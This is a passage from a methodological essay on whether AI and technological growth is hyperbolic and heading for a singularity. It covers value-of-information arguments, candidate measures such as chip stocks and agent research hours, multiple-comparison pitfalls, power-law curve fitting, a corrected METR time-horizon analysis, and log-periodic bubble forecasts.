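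This moves the problem to the preparation itself, which enormous stakes seem to justify at almost any probability. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why there's no comfortable escape. They imagine someone with a ticket for one more year of life. A devil offers a series of trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and reduces the chance of getting them by 0.1%. Each trade looks excellent, but after 50,000 of them the chance of getting anything is below one in 10²¹. Any theory must accept one of three things:

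- Recklessness, which means giving up a sure thing, however good, for a tiny chance of something vast.
- Timidity, which can mean refusing an arbitrarily large gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk.
- Non-transitivity, which means that A can be better than B, and B better than C, without A being better than C.

Putting an upper limit on how good an outcome can be leads to timidity, and so can ignoring all probabilities below some cutoff. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, argues that refusing long shots has worse consequences than accepting them. One consequence of refusing them is that people must often rank options differently from how they know they would rank them if they learned more, which is hard to reconcile with the idea behind Good's theorem.

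Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* gives a more practical reply, which is that evidence often isn't fine-grained enough to support a definite probability for a very unlikely outcome, and that in some of those cases there are good reasons to treat the probability as zero. This fits the singularity well, because the reasoning behind the priors can perhaps separate 5% from 0.5%, but not one in a billion from one in a trillion. At such odds a government also couldn't know that preparing was safer. Preparation might cause a disaster, for instance by starting a race, and a one-in-a-billion chance of that would cancel a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing one.

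None of these replies gives a reason to ignore a prior of a few percent. People sensibly insure their houses against fires, which are much less likely than that. Pascal's mugging is a serious problem only for versions of the hypothesis with a prior close to zero, such as the claim that intelligence will become infinite. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 6 would still leave the probability of those versions close to zero.

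### Whether and when

The original conjecture is meant to give a date, but the worked example concerns only whether a singularity is near. These questions can matter for different decisions. Suppose a government is certain a singularity will come, and thinks it equally likely to be 10 or 30 years away. A crash programme of preparation costs 25 and takes five years, while a slow one costs 10 and takes twenty. Either prevents a loss of 100 if it finishes before the singularity. Evidence about whether a singularity will come is worthless to this government. Without a date, it should choose the crash programme, because the slow one has an expected total cost of 60. If it knew the date, it would spend either 25 or 10, an average of 17.5, so knowing the date is worth 7.5.

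A small shift in the odds would be worth nothing, because the crash programme is better unless the chance of the early date is below 15%. *How important are accurate AI timelines* (2022) reaches a similar conclusion from a model of how quickly a funder should spend on AI safety. If a funder is almost certain of a medium wait and then comes to expect a short one, adjusting its spending to match raises its utility by 40%. The opposite change raises it by 20%. Small changes in confidence matter much less. These figures depend on best guesses for the model's parameters, but the pattern fits a case where only a large change in belief alters the plan.

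A fitted curve may not be precise enough to cause such a change. Johansen and Sornette's date of 2052 has a margin of ten years either way. In Li and colleagues' model, if the singularity is 30 years away on average, the random timing of improvements alone would give its date a standard deviation of about 7 to 17 years, depending on the size of each improvement.

The critical time is also too late to serve as a deadline. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues that many plans need to produce results before AI causes dramatic changes, such as a doubling of the global rate of technological progress. On a hyperbola, the growth rate doubles when half of the time left before the critical time has passed. If the critical time is 2052, the growth rate reaches twice its end-of-2026 level around 2039.

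Some campaigners see little use in refining dates. *Enough about AI timelines*, by the leader of PauseAI US, a group that wants an indefinite pause in the development of the most advanced AI, argues that most updates don't affect the case for a strong intervention. In the formula, V is zero for anyone who would do the same thing under every plausible date. But the date can still affect the decisions of people who have to schedule spending or choose between a long degree and immediate work.

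*Why AGI timeline research discourse might be overrated* recalls David Collingridge's dilemma, that many attempts to govern a technology come either too early, when people know too little, or too late, when change is harder. Collingridge favoured reversible measures that governments could adjust as they learned. Such measures also weaken the case for a test. If a first step cost 1 instead of 10 and still averted the loss of 100, it would be worth taking at any probability above 1%, and a government with a prior of 5% should take it whatever the test showed.

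## What to measure and what result would count

The worked example assumed a test with known error rates. The phase-transition conjecture doesn't yet have one, because its equations describe "science" and "science-producing power", and nobody measures either directly. The forum writer who proposed it suggests five substitutes:

- computing power, with human brains included
- scientists, plus the computing power they use for science
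- hours that people and computers spend on science
- published papers and computer code
- stored data

Papers, code and data would serve as measures of science, and the other measures would track research power. The model predicts that both become infinite on the same date, which is a much stricter requirement than that some measure curves upwards.

The test also depends on whether a series counts a total or what each year adds to it. Under dx/dt = kx^r, additions grow as the r-th power of the total. When the total triples, additions should rise ninefold if r is 2, threefold if growth is exponential, and less than threefold if percentage growth is slowing. This gives a quick check on any series that reports both.

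### Computing power and the worth of a brain

The forum writer hoped that chipmakers' sales figures would supply the first series. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* now comes close to supplying it, with estimates for AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. Epoch, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, converts all the estimates into equivalents of Nvidia's widely used H100 chip.

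By the end of 2025, companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The total tripled that year, and the capacity added was 2.7 times that added in 2024. Additions grew slightly less than the total, so r is about 0.9, just short of exponential growth. A hyperbola with q = 1 that tripled in 2025 would become infinite in mid-2026.

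The growth rate has also fallen, whereas in hyperbolic growth it would rise. Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Growth may have slowed further, but the signs of this aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

A commenter on the original proposal expected exponential growth because the price of computing falls exponentially and the chip industry grows roughly exponentially. Combining the two trends gives another exponential. The forum writer objected that the industry graph covered too few years and showed revenue instead of chips. Data on AI supercomputers now support the commenter. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months, because the number of chips and performance per chip both grew 1.6-fold a year.

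The way an estimate is compiled can also change the shape of a curve. In Epoch AI's quarterly table, chips from AMD, Huawei and Amazon first appear in 2024. Total new capacity in the table rises 73% between the last quarter of 2023 and the first of 2024, but capacity from Nvidia and Google, which appear in both quarters, rises only 30%. Epoch AI also fills in some quarters by assuming constant sales over a longer period, and doesn't subtract retired chips.

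The forum writer wouldn't expect a clean power law from machines alone, since the theory also counts human brains. The writer guesses that a person might count for about as much as a smartphone, because most of what a brain does adds nothing to knowledge, and would fit the exact rate to the data. This leaves a lot of freedom in the fit. With about 8.2 billion people, machines made up 0.2% of the combined total at the end of 2025 if an H100 counts as one person, and 71% if it counts as a thousand.

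The total number of people and machines can also grow at a rising rate when neither group does so alone. Suppose an H100 is worth one person, population grows by 0.8% a year and the stock of chips triples every year, with no feedback. The last column of the table gives the critical time a forecaster would calculate from each year's growth, assuming q = 1.

| Year | Machines' share at year's end | Growth of the total | Calculated critical time |
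|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 0.7% | 1.3% | 2104 |
| 2028 | 6% | 5% | 2048 |
| 2030 | 36% | 33% | 2034 |
| 2031 | 63% | 73% | 2033 |
| 2032 | 83% | 126% | 2033 |
| 2034 | 98% | 188% | 2035 |
| 2036 | 99.7% | 199% | 2037 |

This example has no singularity, because the total only switches from slow exponential growth to fast exponential growth. But in the early 2030s, the forecaster would see growth rates rising sharply and three estimates in a row agreeing on a date about a year or two away. After the switch, the estimated date moves a year later every year. Counting each chip as ten people shifts the whole pattern about two years earlier. Anyone who adds brains and computers together therefore has to show that a hyperbola fits better than the sum of two exponentials, not just better than a single exponential.

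Even exponential growth in computing power will soon require the economy to change. Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres is almost 1% of world output in 2026. If that spending doubled every year, it would equal today's entire world output in about seven years.

### Scientists and hours of research

Counting only scientists and the computing power they use would exclude people who do no research and chips used to recommend videos. The closest data series to this measure is Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which estimates how much computing power five leading AI developers use. It leaves out the rest of science and includes chips used to serve customers.

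OpenAI, one of the five, increased its capacity from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million a year after that. This is about fourfold growth each year, again close to exponential. OpenAI's capacity has grown faster than the world's because its share of the world's chips has been rising, which can't continue indefinitely. In an example from Epoch AI, two developers that together hold 20% of the total and grow a third faster than the total would hold about 80% within five years. Their growth would then have to slow to the world's pace.

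Research effort can be measured in hours, which are a natural unit. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that AI agents in its research organisation worked fewer hours than its people until June 2026. By the middle of August, they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every human working day. If an agent's hour counts the same as a person's, the total roughly doubled in two and a half months, from about 2 days of work per human day to 4.1. A hyperbola with q = 1 through those two points becomes infinite in late October 2026. That date passed without a singularity, which is unsurprising because two points are too few for a reliable forecast.

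An hour of an agent's work isn't equal to an hour of a person's. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. Money is another unit, and Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that the value of the coding agents' work for OpenAI's researchers had recently been doubling roughly every month. But a chart that Willison (2026) discusses shows the median researcher's daily use steady at around $150 from June into July, then climbing to about $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that researchers had gained access to a new model, later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, the steepest part of the curve reflects a single event, and treating it as a trend will give a date that is far too early.

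### Papers, code and stored data

In both versions of the two-equation model, science diverges with q = 1. If the total number of papers measures science, the number published each year should diverge with q = 2, so fitting the yearly figures with q = 1 will give the wrong date.

*Where is the acceleration of science?* (2026) looks for an "explosion" of research in any field, using about 70,000 papers and twenty years of records from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers. It separates growth in the number of papers from growth in the results per paper, and only the second would mean that scientists were learning more from each paper. Bellina and colleagues' much longer patent record shows only exponential growth.

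AI is now making these counts harder to interpret. The share of mathematics papers on arXiv that acknowledge AI use rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, according to Epoch AI. This share can't diverge because it can't exceed 100%, but its rise shows how fast people are changing the way they write papers. If AI cuts the work of writing a paper to a tenth, the number of papers could rise sharply while knowledge grows no faster than before. Code has the same problem, and OpenAI warns that the amount of code its researchers write is easy to count but has an uncertain relationship to research progress.

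Stored data has the weakest connection to science, because a second copy of a film counts as much as a new measurement. The commenter found an industry report on the world's data whose graph looked exponential, but the commenter and the forum writer suspected that someone had simply drawn the curve. A survey covering 1986 to 2007 seemed more reliable. In it, the growth of storage and computing looked exponential, and only communication bandwidth grew faster than exponentially.

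Bandwidth might have been a proxy for the interdependence of distant people, which should also diverge under the phase-transition analogy. It had grown about fortyfold from 2000 to 2007, and the commenter calculated that if its doubling time had kept halving every seven years, it would have grown roughly a billionfold by 2021. The commenter's own data use had risen perhaps a thousandfold to a hundred-thousandfold, so the acceleration had probably ended. One person's data use is weak evidence, but this growth was at least ten thousand times less than projected, so the estimate could be far off without changing the conclusion.

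None of the five candidates measures how long a round of feedback takes (the generation time), which is decisive in Ord's theorem. Ord suggests that governments might require leading AI companies to report generation times, especially for a model's initial training and its later training by trial and error. These times would probably be more informative than any of the five candidates.

### How the scale can create or hide a singularity

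Whether AI's progress is super-exponential can depend entirely on the scale used to measure it, as with Elo ratings. For example, if a measure grows double-exponentially, its logarithm grows only exponentially.

A true singularity is still a singularity after taking logarithms, and Ord extends this to any two measures he calls similar, meaning that neither can grow without limit unless the other does too. The conjecture depends more on the choice of measure, because it predicts a power law. If x = 1/(t_c − t), then log x = −log(t_c − t), which reaches infinity at the same date but isn't a power law. A thousandth of a year before t_c, x is 1,000 and its natural logarithm is only about 7. Someone who searched the logged data for a power law could miss the singularity. The critical exponent q also depends on the scale, since squaring x doubles q. Unless there is a natural unit of science, the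 theory can't predict a particular value of q.

Two measures of the same improvement can follow different curves. Suppose a machine makes mistakes on 10% of tasks of one kind and its error rate falls by one percentage point a year. Its accuracy rises in a straight line, from 90% to 95% after five years, 99% after nine and 100% after ten. Over the same period, the average number of tasks between mistakes rises from 10 to 20 to 100 and then to infinity. This second measure follows an exact hyperbola with q = 1 and a real critical time, but all that happens at that time is that the machine stops making mistakes on that kind of task.

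Physicists met a similar problem with black holes. The equations that Karl Schwarzschild published in 1916 give an infinity at the edge of a black hole, and it took decades to establish that this came from the choice of coordinates. The infinity at the centre remains under any choice. Ord recommends checking whether any infinity in a measure of AI comes from the choice of measure. METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like the time between mistakes. Ord adds that it measures how long AI can work, not how fast, so an infinite value needn't shorten the rounds of feedback. Much recent progress has come from training on tasks whose answers a computer can check, so AI could stop improving at other tasks even with unlimited computing power.

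Measures of hardware can also give different growth rates for the same chips. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the capacity of all AI chips sold so far grew 2.6-fold in simple arithmetic operations and 4.6-fold in Epoch's measure of how many AI agents they could run at once. A Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), adds that the chips sold in the later quarter provided 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier. Because this is less than the 4.6-fold growth in the total, r is about 0.8 even on the faster-growing measure. According to the report, the latest chip generation brought an eightfold gain per chip, and Epoch expects a gain of about 2.2-fold from the next.

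### The cost of searching

The forum writer proposes drawing up a list of quantities and checking whether at least one clearly follows a power law. The writer also recognises the danger of picking out a lucky series. Suppose there are five independent quantities, and each has a 10% chance of looking hyperbolic when no singularity is coming. The chance of at least one false signal is

1 − 0.9⁵ = 0.41

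If at least one of the five series would show a signal 60% of the time with a true singularity and 41% of the time without one, the likelihood ratio of a signal is 0.60/0.41, or about 1.5. A signal would then raise a prior of 5% only to about 7%, and no signal in any series would lower it to 3.4%. A signal in one series chosen beforehand, with a 60% detection rate and a 10% false positive rate, would raise the same prior to 24%.

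There are more than five possible analyses if the analyst can also choose how to measure each quantity. Each might allow a total or a yearly figure, a logged or unlogged scale, and three starting dates, which makes 60 analyses. If these were independent, at least one would give a false signal 99.8% of the time. They overlap, so the true figure is lower, but it is still above 41%.

Cam Pedersen's *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* is a good example of such a search, partly because the February 2026 essay is so open about its method. Pedersen collected five series:

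- scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for AI models
- the amount of text a dollar buys from a model
- the time between major model releases
- the share of code written by the AI assistant Copilot
- the number of arXiv papers on AI that mention "emergent" behaviour

For each of the five series, Pedersen fitted hyperbolas with a range of critical times and looked for a date that gave a better fit than earlier or later ones. Only the "emergent" papers had such a date, in 2034. The fits for the other four kept improving as the critical time moved later, because a hyperbola with a distant critical time is almost a straight line. When all five series had to share one critical time, the best fit was at the latest date the search allowed.

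The essay excludes any series without a peak when it calculates the final date, so the date comes from the papers alone. When a reader pointed out that three of the exam scores were wrong, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond, since the exam had no influence on it. Excluding those series is sensible for finding the best date if there is a singularity, but it's a poor way to decide whether there is one, because it discards the four negative results.

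Those negative results are also weaker evidence than they look. Exam scores and shares of code can't exceed 100%, so neither series could have diverged, and the code series had only two data points. Pedersen took the logarithm of the amount of text per dollar, so the straight line means exponential growth. The essay's conclusion that machines are improving "at a constant rate" therefore depends partly on the scale used. The one positive result has no known mechanism, so it should move a 5% prior by even less than the two percentage points in the calculation.

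An honest search can still produce strong evidence. The simplest precaution is to publish the list of quantities and the method before looking at the data, and to cut the false-alarm rate for each series to about 2%. For five series, this brings the overall rate back to about 10%, but the stricter test misses more true cases.

The test works better if it requires at least two series to look hyperbolic, with dates within five years of each other. If false dates are spread evenly over fifty years, five unrelated series would pass by chance only about 1.8% of the time. If the test would detect a true singularity 40% of the time, the likelihood ratio is 22, and a positive result raises a prior of 5% to 54%. The calculation fails for series with a common cause, such as chips and the agents that run on them. A convincing pair would include one measure of research power and one of science.

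### Revision or rescue

One of the conjecture's predictions has already failed, and its proponents kept the conjecture by changing what they measure. Scientists often revise theories this way. The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed that a revision is good if it predicts something new that turns out to be true, and bad if it only explains away the failure.

The forum writer defends the old prediction as nearly right, but only by comparing it with later forecasts, and no one yet knows whether any of those is right. In 1960, population data put the singularity 66 years away. Later forecasts of a technological singularity range from about 2030 to 2100, which is 70 to 140 years after 1960, so by that comparison the prediction was wrong by a factor of about two at worst. A factor of two is also a wide margin, since it would count any date from 1993 to 2092 as a success. A guess made in 1960 with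 no data could easily have landed in that range.

The revision could yield a new prediction, because population data from before 1960 already fix the old curve. The hyperbola used earlier, which diverges in 2027, requires research power equal to about 34 billion people at the start of 2021 and 201 billion at the start of 2026. Subtracting the actual population leaves about 26 billion and 193 billion for machines to supply.

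Dividing 193 billion by 20 million H100-equivalents makes each one worth nearly 10,000 people. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's total computing power has grown 2.3-fold a year since 2019, which suggests a few hundred thousand H100-equivalents in 2021, each worth roughly 100,000 people. The value of an H100-equivalent would therefore have had to fall about tenfold in five years, when much better software should have raised it.

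An advocate could reply that ordinary computers did much of the work in 2021 and belong in the total. Perhaps they do, but choosing what to include after seeing the result protects the theory from failing. Replacing population was a reasonable proposal, but so far it has only shielded the theory from contrary data, without providing evidence for it. It would become a fair revision if someone fixed the exchange rate by an independent method, such as comparing how much research people do with and without AI, and the combined total then followed a curve they had published beforehand.

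### Results that would settle something

The best test of a fitted curve is data not used to fit it. How long the test takes depends on how fast the series grows. If a hyperbola with q = 1 has 25 years left before its singularity, after five years it is only about 2% above an exponential with the same initial growth rate, and after ten years it is 12% above. If it has one year left, the gap is already 21% after six months. Telling the two curves apart may therefore take decades for slow series such as world output, but can take only months for series on AI.

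A forecaster can also track how the estimated critical time changes. If growth is truly hyperbolic, the estimate stays the same, apart from noise. If growth is exponential, the estimated time remaining is constant, so the date moves exactly one year later every year. If growth is slower than exponential, the date moves later by more than a year every year. Growth that accelerates without diverging can keep the estimate steady for a while, as in the table of people and chips, but it must eventually continue past the estimated date.

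| Version of the hypothesis | Would support it | Would weaken it | Would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past growth was hyperbolic | New historical estimates fall on a curve fitted without them | An exponential in several stages predicts them equally well | Better estimates show a constant growth rate over the whole period |
| A named quantity is growing hyperbolically now | A published curve predicts several later values better than its rivals, and its date stays put | The date recedes | The growth rate falls for good while the quantity is far below any stated ceiling |
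| Research power and science drive each other towards one date | Independent measures of both agree on the date, with a fixed exchange rate for computers | The exchange rate has to change to keep the fit | Research power grows many times over and science grows no faster |
| AI will improve itself explosively | Progress keeps accelerating after AI takes over research, even with a fixed number of chips | Generation times stop falling early | AI does all the research, and progress still slows |
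| A fitted date marks a break in history | The break arrives near a date published well in advance | Small changes in the data move the date by decades | The date passes without a break |

The words "any stated ceiling" matter because every real quantity must eventually stop growing hyperbolically. Johansen and Sornette attributed slowing growth to finite size, but an advocate who names a ceiling beforehand can't use that explanation if growth slows well below it.

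By these standards, AI computing power is not now growing hyperbolically. Its growth rate has fallen since 2023, and there is no sign yet that the total is close to a physical limit. This is little evidence against the claim that AI will improve itself explosively, because under that claim growth should accelerate only after machines take over research. That condition also makes the claim harder to refute, since if progress stays exponential, an advocate can always say that people still do some essential part of the work. To be testable, the claim needs a definition of full automation that doesn't depend on whether an explosion has followed.

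## How a power law is fitted and compared with rival curves

Other people can test a published curve fairly only if they can repeat the steps that produced it. For a power-law divergence, x = A/(t_c − t)^q, the steps are graphing the data, searching for t_c, estimating how far t_c could move without spoiling the fit, and comparing the power law with other curves.

### Checking the shape on a graph

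1/x falls in a straight line when q = 1 and reaches zero at t_c. A forecaster can therefore plot 1/x against time and look for a straight line without choosing t_c first. *Explaining the Mechanism of Growth in the Past Two Million Years* (2017) recommends this graph because hyperbolas, which grow slowly for a long time and then fast for a short time, are easy to misread. According to the paper, a straight line over a wide enough range can only mean hyperbolic growth. That is true of perfect data, but a noisy exponential that has only doubled also looks nearly straight on this graph. The graph also squeezes the latest and most informative values into a narrow strip near zero. If q isn't 1, the forecaster has to plot 1/x^(1/q) instead, which means guessing q.

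Plotting the growth rate against the level avoids the guess. If dx/dt = kx^r, the percentage growth rate is kx^(r − 1), so on logarithmic axes the points lie on a line with slope r − 1, which equals 1/q. *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) also uses the growth rate to identify hyperbolas.

The drawback is noise. If growth is 2% a year and each yearly reading has an error of 1%, the calculated growth rate has an error of about 1.4 percentage points. The same error can also affect both axes, because a reading that is too high raises the apparent level and lowers the apparent growth that follows. This can hide a real acceleration.

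### Searching for the critical time

Taking logarithms of the formula gives

ln x = ln A − q ln(t_c − t)

For any given t_c, this is the equation of a straight line, so ordinary regression finds A and q. The search then has four steps:

1. Choose a value of t_c later than the last data point.
2. Find the best A and q for that value, and record S, the sum of the squared errors.
3. Repeat for many values of t_c.
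4. Take the value with the smallest S as the best estimate.

The values of S also show how precise the estimate is. Filimonov, Demos and Sornette (2016), in *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast*, apply this method to a more complicated model of stock market bubbles. If errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the likelihood of any t_c relative to the best one is

R = (S_min/S)^(n/2)

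where n is the number of data points. Keeping every date with R above about 0.15 gives an approximate 95% interval. With 50 data points, that includes any date whose squared error is no more than 8% above the minimum.

A single best date can therefore be misleading. When Filimonov and colleagues fitted their model to the 180 days of the Shanghai stock index ending on 12 June 2015, two critical times fitted well, 18 June and about 8 July. The likelihood ratio between them was only 1.56, too small to favour either. The index had peaked on 12 June, and by 8 July it had lost 32%. Even the interval is usually too narrow, because the method treats the other constants as if they were known exactly at each date, so the paper adds a correction.

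For growth data, the interval may have no upper end. For example, the best fit may be at year 100, while year 200, year 1,000 and every later date also pass the cutoff. The data are then compatible with an exponential.

### Why t_c and q trade off

The growth rate is q/(t_c − t), so doubling both q and the time remaining, t_c − t, leaves the rate unchanged. A series with a well-measured growth rate may therefore fit many combinations of q and t_c. Each curve in the table starts at 1 and reaches 2 in year 50.

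| q | Feedback exponent r | Critical time | Year 25 | Year 60 | Year 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 3 | year 67 | 1.26 | 3.16 | already past t_c |
| 1 | 2 | year 100 | 1.33 | 2.50 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 1.5 | year 171 | 1.37 | 2.38 | 3.54 |
| 3 | 1.33 | year 242 | 1.39 | 2.35 | 3.33 |
| Exponential | 1 | none | 1.41 | 2.30 | 3.03 |

In year 25, the highest value is only 12% above the lowest, yet the critical times range from year 67 to infinity. The table includes the exponential because it is the limit of the other curves. If q and t_c increase together so that the initial growth rate stays at g, the power law approaches e^(gt).

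To separate t_c from q, a forecaster has to measure how fast the growth rate itself is rising. The growth rate's percentage growth is 1/(t_c − t), which doesn't depend on q. Estimating it requires taking differences between noisy differences, so the series has to be either very accurate or very long.

Fixing q beforehand narrows the interval for t_c, but that interval is only as trustworthy as the reason for choosing q. The models of people and ideas allow any q from 1 to 2, and in this example the estimated date of the singularity shifts by 71 years across that range.

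### Choosing the rivals

When growth has accelerated, any curve with a rising growth rate may fit the data better than a simple exponential, so a better fit than the exponential is only weak evidence for a power law. A fair comparison includes several other curves.

| Curve | Constants to fit | Percentage growth rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, Ae^(kt) | 2 | Constant |
| Exponential with one change of rate | 4 | Jumps once |
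| Double exponential, exp(a + e^(b + ct)) | 3 | Rises exponentially but stays finite |
| Power-law divergence, A/(t_c − t)^q | 3 | Rises to infinity at t_c |
| Logistic, K/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))) | 3 | Falls towards zero |

*Discovering a Regularity* (2019), a study of 800 years of small-arms technology, includes among its candidates the double exponential and two milder accelerating curves, none of which has a singularity. The exponential with a change of rate covers cases like the earlier example of people and chips because, as the Foresight Institute's *Singularity or Bust* points out, a switch to faster growth also produces an upward curve on a logarithmic graph.

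The logistic and the similar Gompertz curve are the most common S-shaped curves in technology forecasting, according to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024). Far below its ceiling K, a logistic is almost identical to an exponential, so K is hard to estimate from the data until growth slows.

A curve with more constants will usually fit better even if the extra flexibility only follows noise. Information criteria correct for this by adding a penalty for each of the p constants. The two most common are

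AIC = n ln(S/n) + 2p

BIC = n ln(S/n) + p ln n

and the curve with the lowest score wins. With 50 data points, each extra constant costs 2 under AIC and 3.9 under BIC. Both formulas assume independent errors. Historical population estimates often break this rule, because researchers fill in missing years by drawing smooth lines between better-known ones. A thousand yearly figures may then contain no more information than a few dozen real estimates.

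A forecaster can test the curves on unseen data by fitting each one to the first three-quarters of a series and comparing how well they predict the rest. If a hyperbola's t_c falls inside the later period, its prediction there is infinite and the curve has failed. Leaving out such failures would make hyperbolas look more accurate than they are. A curve can also be tested by extending it backwards. The curve that von Foerster and his colleagues proposed for world population fitted two thousand years of data well. According to Bellina and colleagues, von Foerster's group calculated that it equalled one person nearly 200 billion years ago, more than ten times the age of the universe.

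### Why early data can't decide

The more a series has grown, the easier it is to tell a hyperbola from an exponential. The hyperbola with t_c = 100 and q = 1 doubles between year 0 and year 50, and over that period it stays within about 6% of an exponential with the same start and end values. Between year 0 and year 90 it grows tenfold, and at the midpoint of that period it is about 42% below the matching exponential.

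These figures depend only on G, the factor by which x grows over the period. Halfway through the period, an exponential has reached √G times its starting value. On a hyperbola, 1/x falls in a straight line, so x has reached 2G/(1 + G) times its starting value. The ratio of the hyperbola to the exponential is therefore 2√G/(1 + G). This puts the hyperbola 20% lower for fourfold growth and 80% lower for hundredfold growth, whether the growth took a decade or a millennium.

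Noise makes early data even less useful. Suppose the hyperbola is the true curve, and a forecaster has a reading for every year from 0 to 50, each with an independent error of about 10%. The best-fitting exponential is typically within 2% of the hyperbola, so the data are expected to favor the hyperbola by a likelihood ratio of only about 2. The forecaster would choose the hyperbola a little less than half the time using AIC, and about a quarter of the time using BIC. If the readings continue to year 90, the typical gap between the two curves rises to about 16%, and the forecaster would almost always choose the hyperbola using either criterion.

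By then only ten years remain, and the forecaster learns which curve is right mainly because the most dramatic growth has already begun. Even a record spanning a tenfold or hundredfold range can't establish that the same curve will continue, because Ord's objection to measuring feedback over a limited range also applies to fitted curves.

### The dispute over METR's time horizons

In 2025, shortly after METR published its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5, Valentin2026 applied the phase-transition conjecture to AI ability. *Hyperbolic trend with upcoming singularity fits METR capabilities estimates* compared an exponential with power laws for several fixed values of q. With q = 1, the power law's mean squared error was a third of the exponential's, and higher values of q fitted better still.

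| q | Fitted critical time | Time from month-long tasks to t_c |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 November 2025 | about a day |
| 2 | 6 May 2026 | about a month |
| 3 | 15 November 2026 | nearly 4 months |
| 4 | 29 May 2027 | about 7 months |
| 5 | 11 December 2027 | about a year |

Here the trade-off between t_c and q appears in real data, and each step in q moves the date about six months later. Valentin2026 stopped at q = 3 because critical exponents in physics are usually close to 1, and because AI that could do month-long tasks should soon be able to do tasks of any length. The second reason relied on a remark by METR's Nikola Jurkovic, who replied that this was not what the remark meant. Like Ord, Valentin2026 cautioned that an infinite time horizon would not itself be a technological singularity.

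Another LessWrong user, gjm, read the code and found the comparison was invalid. Valentin2026 had fitted the power laws to the raw time horizons but the exponential to their logarithms, and then judged the curves by their errors on the raw values.

The choice of scale matters because time horizons cover a wide range. An error of 10% is 12 minutes for a two-hour time horizon and 6 seconds for a one-minute one. A fit to logarithms treats these errors as equal. In a fit to raw values, the squared error for the longer horizon is 14,400 times as large, so the latest models almost entirely determine the fit. The exponential was bound to look poor because it was judged on a measure that its fitting method did not minimise.

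When gjm fitted both curves the same way, the exponential was the better fit on both scales. The table gives total errors, and the hyperbola in the first row has q = 2.

| Fitted to | Exponential | Hyperbola |
|---|---|---|
| Raw values | 0.107 | 0.209 |
| Logarithms | 1.29 | about 6.9 |

The original post had in effect compared the 1.29 with the 0.209. In an earlier comment, gjm gave 0.141 instead of 0.209, which would not change the ranking. Information criteria would not change it either, because a hyperbola with a fixed q and an exponential both have two adjustable constants. Valentin2026 checked the code, agreed, and added a correction at the top of the post. A second note there is an acknowledgement that the analysis should also have used METR's confidence intervals.

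The original results already contained a warning sign, because the fit kept improving as q rose and the curve became more like an exponential. Since q = 1/(r − 1), a higher q means weaker feedback, with r equal to 2 when q is 1 but only 1.2 when q is 5. (gjm reverses this relation in an aside.)

The corrected comparison is modest evidence for exponential growth up to GPT-5 and weak evidence about what follows. In gjm's tests, a double exponential, which predicts much faster growth than the exponential, fitted about as well. An S-shaped curve, which predicts much slower growth, had a smaller error but has more constants. Epoch AI later made a wider comparison of eight curves.

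The fits can now be tested in a way that doesn't depend on the choice of scale. The critical times for q = 1, 2 and 3 have all passed, and METR's latest time horizons are longer but still finite. The critical times for q = 4 and q = 5 are still to come, but switching to them now would mean accepting values of q that Valentin2026 had ruled out in advance.

### The record in financial markets

Researchers have been fitting power laws with a critical time to financial bubbles since the 1990s, and markets deliver a verdict within months. The theory comes from Johansen, Sornette and others, and it resembles the phase-transition conjecture. Traders copy one another more and more as a bubble grows, much as neighbouring atoms line up in cooling iron, and the price p accelerates towards a critical time:

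ln p = A + B(t_c − t)^m × [1 + C cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + φ)]

B is negative and m lies between 0 and 1, so the price stays finite at t_c while its growth rate goes to infinity. The cosine adds swings that become shorter as t_c approaches. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) notes that the theory ties the acceleration to a rising risk of a crash rather than to a fixed date. Forecasters still use t_c as the most likely time for the bubble to end.

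That date is hard to estimate even when the theory is true. Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, created 1,000 artificial series from the formula, adding noise like that of Hong Kong's Hang Seng index before its 1987 crash. The average estimate of t_c converged on the true value about 60 trading days in advance. But we have only one historical series to fit, and the estimate from any one artificial series had a standard deviation of about half the time remaining, so the 95% interval ran from the day of the estimate to twice the time remaining. On real data, leaving out the swings, which turns the formula into a plain power law, made the estimate of t_c slightly less precise. If the same proportions held for Johansen and Sornette's singularity in 2052, the interval would run from now until about 2078.

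Analysts also have much freedom in fitting the curve. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (2010) re-examined the Hang Seng from 1970 to 2008 and found that only seven of 11 crashes followed a curve with constants in the ranges Johansen and Sornette gave. For four of the eight crashes in the earlier studies, the researchers had dated the start of the bubble later than their own rule implied. They had also fitted raw prices in five cases where the theory called for logarithms, a choice of scale similar to the one behind the METR dispute. The paper also cites a test on the Dow Jones index that gave a warning in only 65 of the 229 periods that were followed by a crash within a year.

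Successful forecasts are hard to judge without a record of the failures. *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?*, an early critique, describes two published forecasts, one right and one wrong, and complains that a later account mentioned only the right one. For the 2008 crash, *Note on log-periodic description of 2008 financial crash* (2010) found that the fitted date matched the market's turning point in only one index, the Hang Seng. However, in *Real-time prediction and post-mortem analysis of the Shanghai 2015 stock market bubble*, Sornette, Demos and colleagues report that their automated system identified that bubble before it burst.

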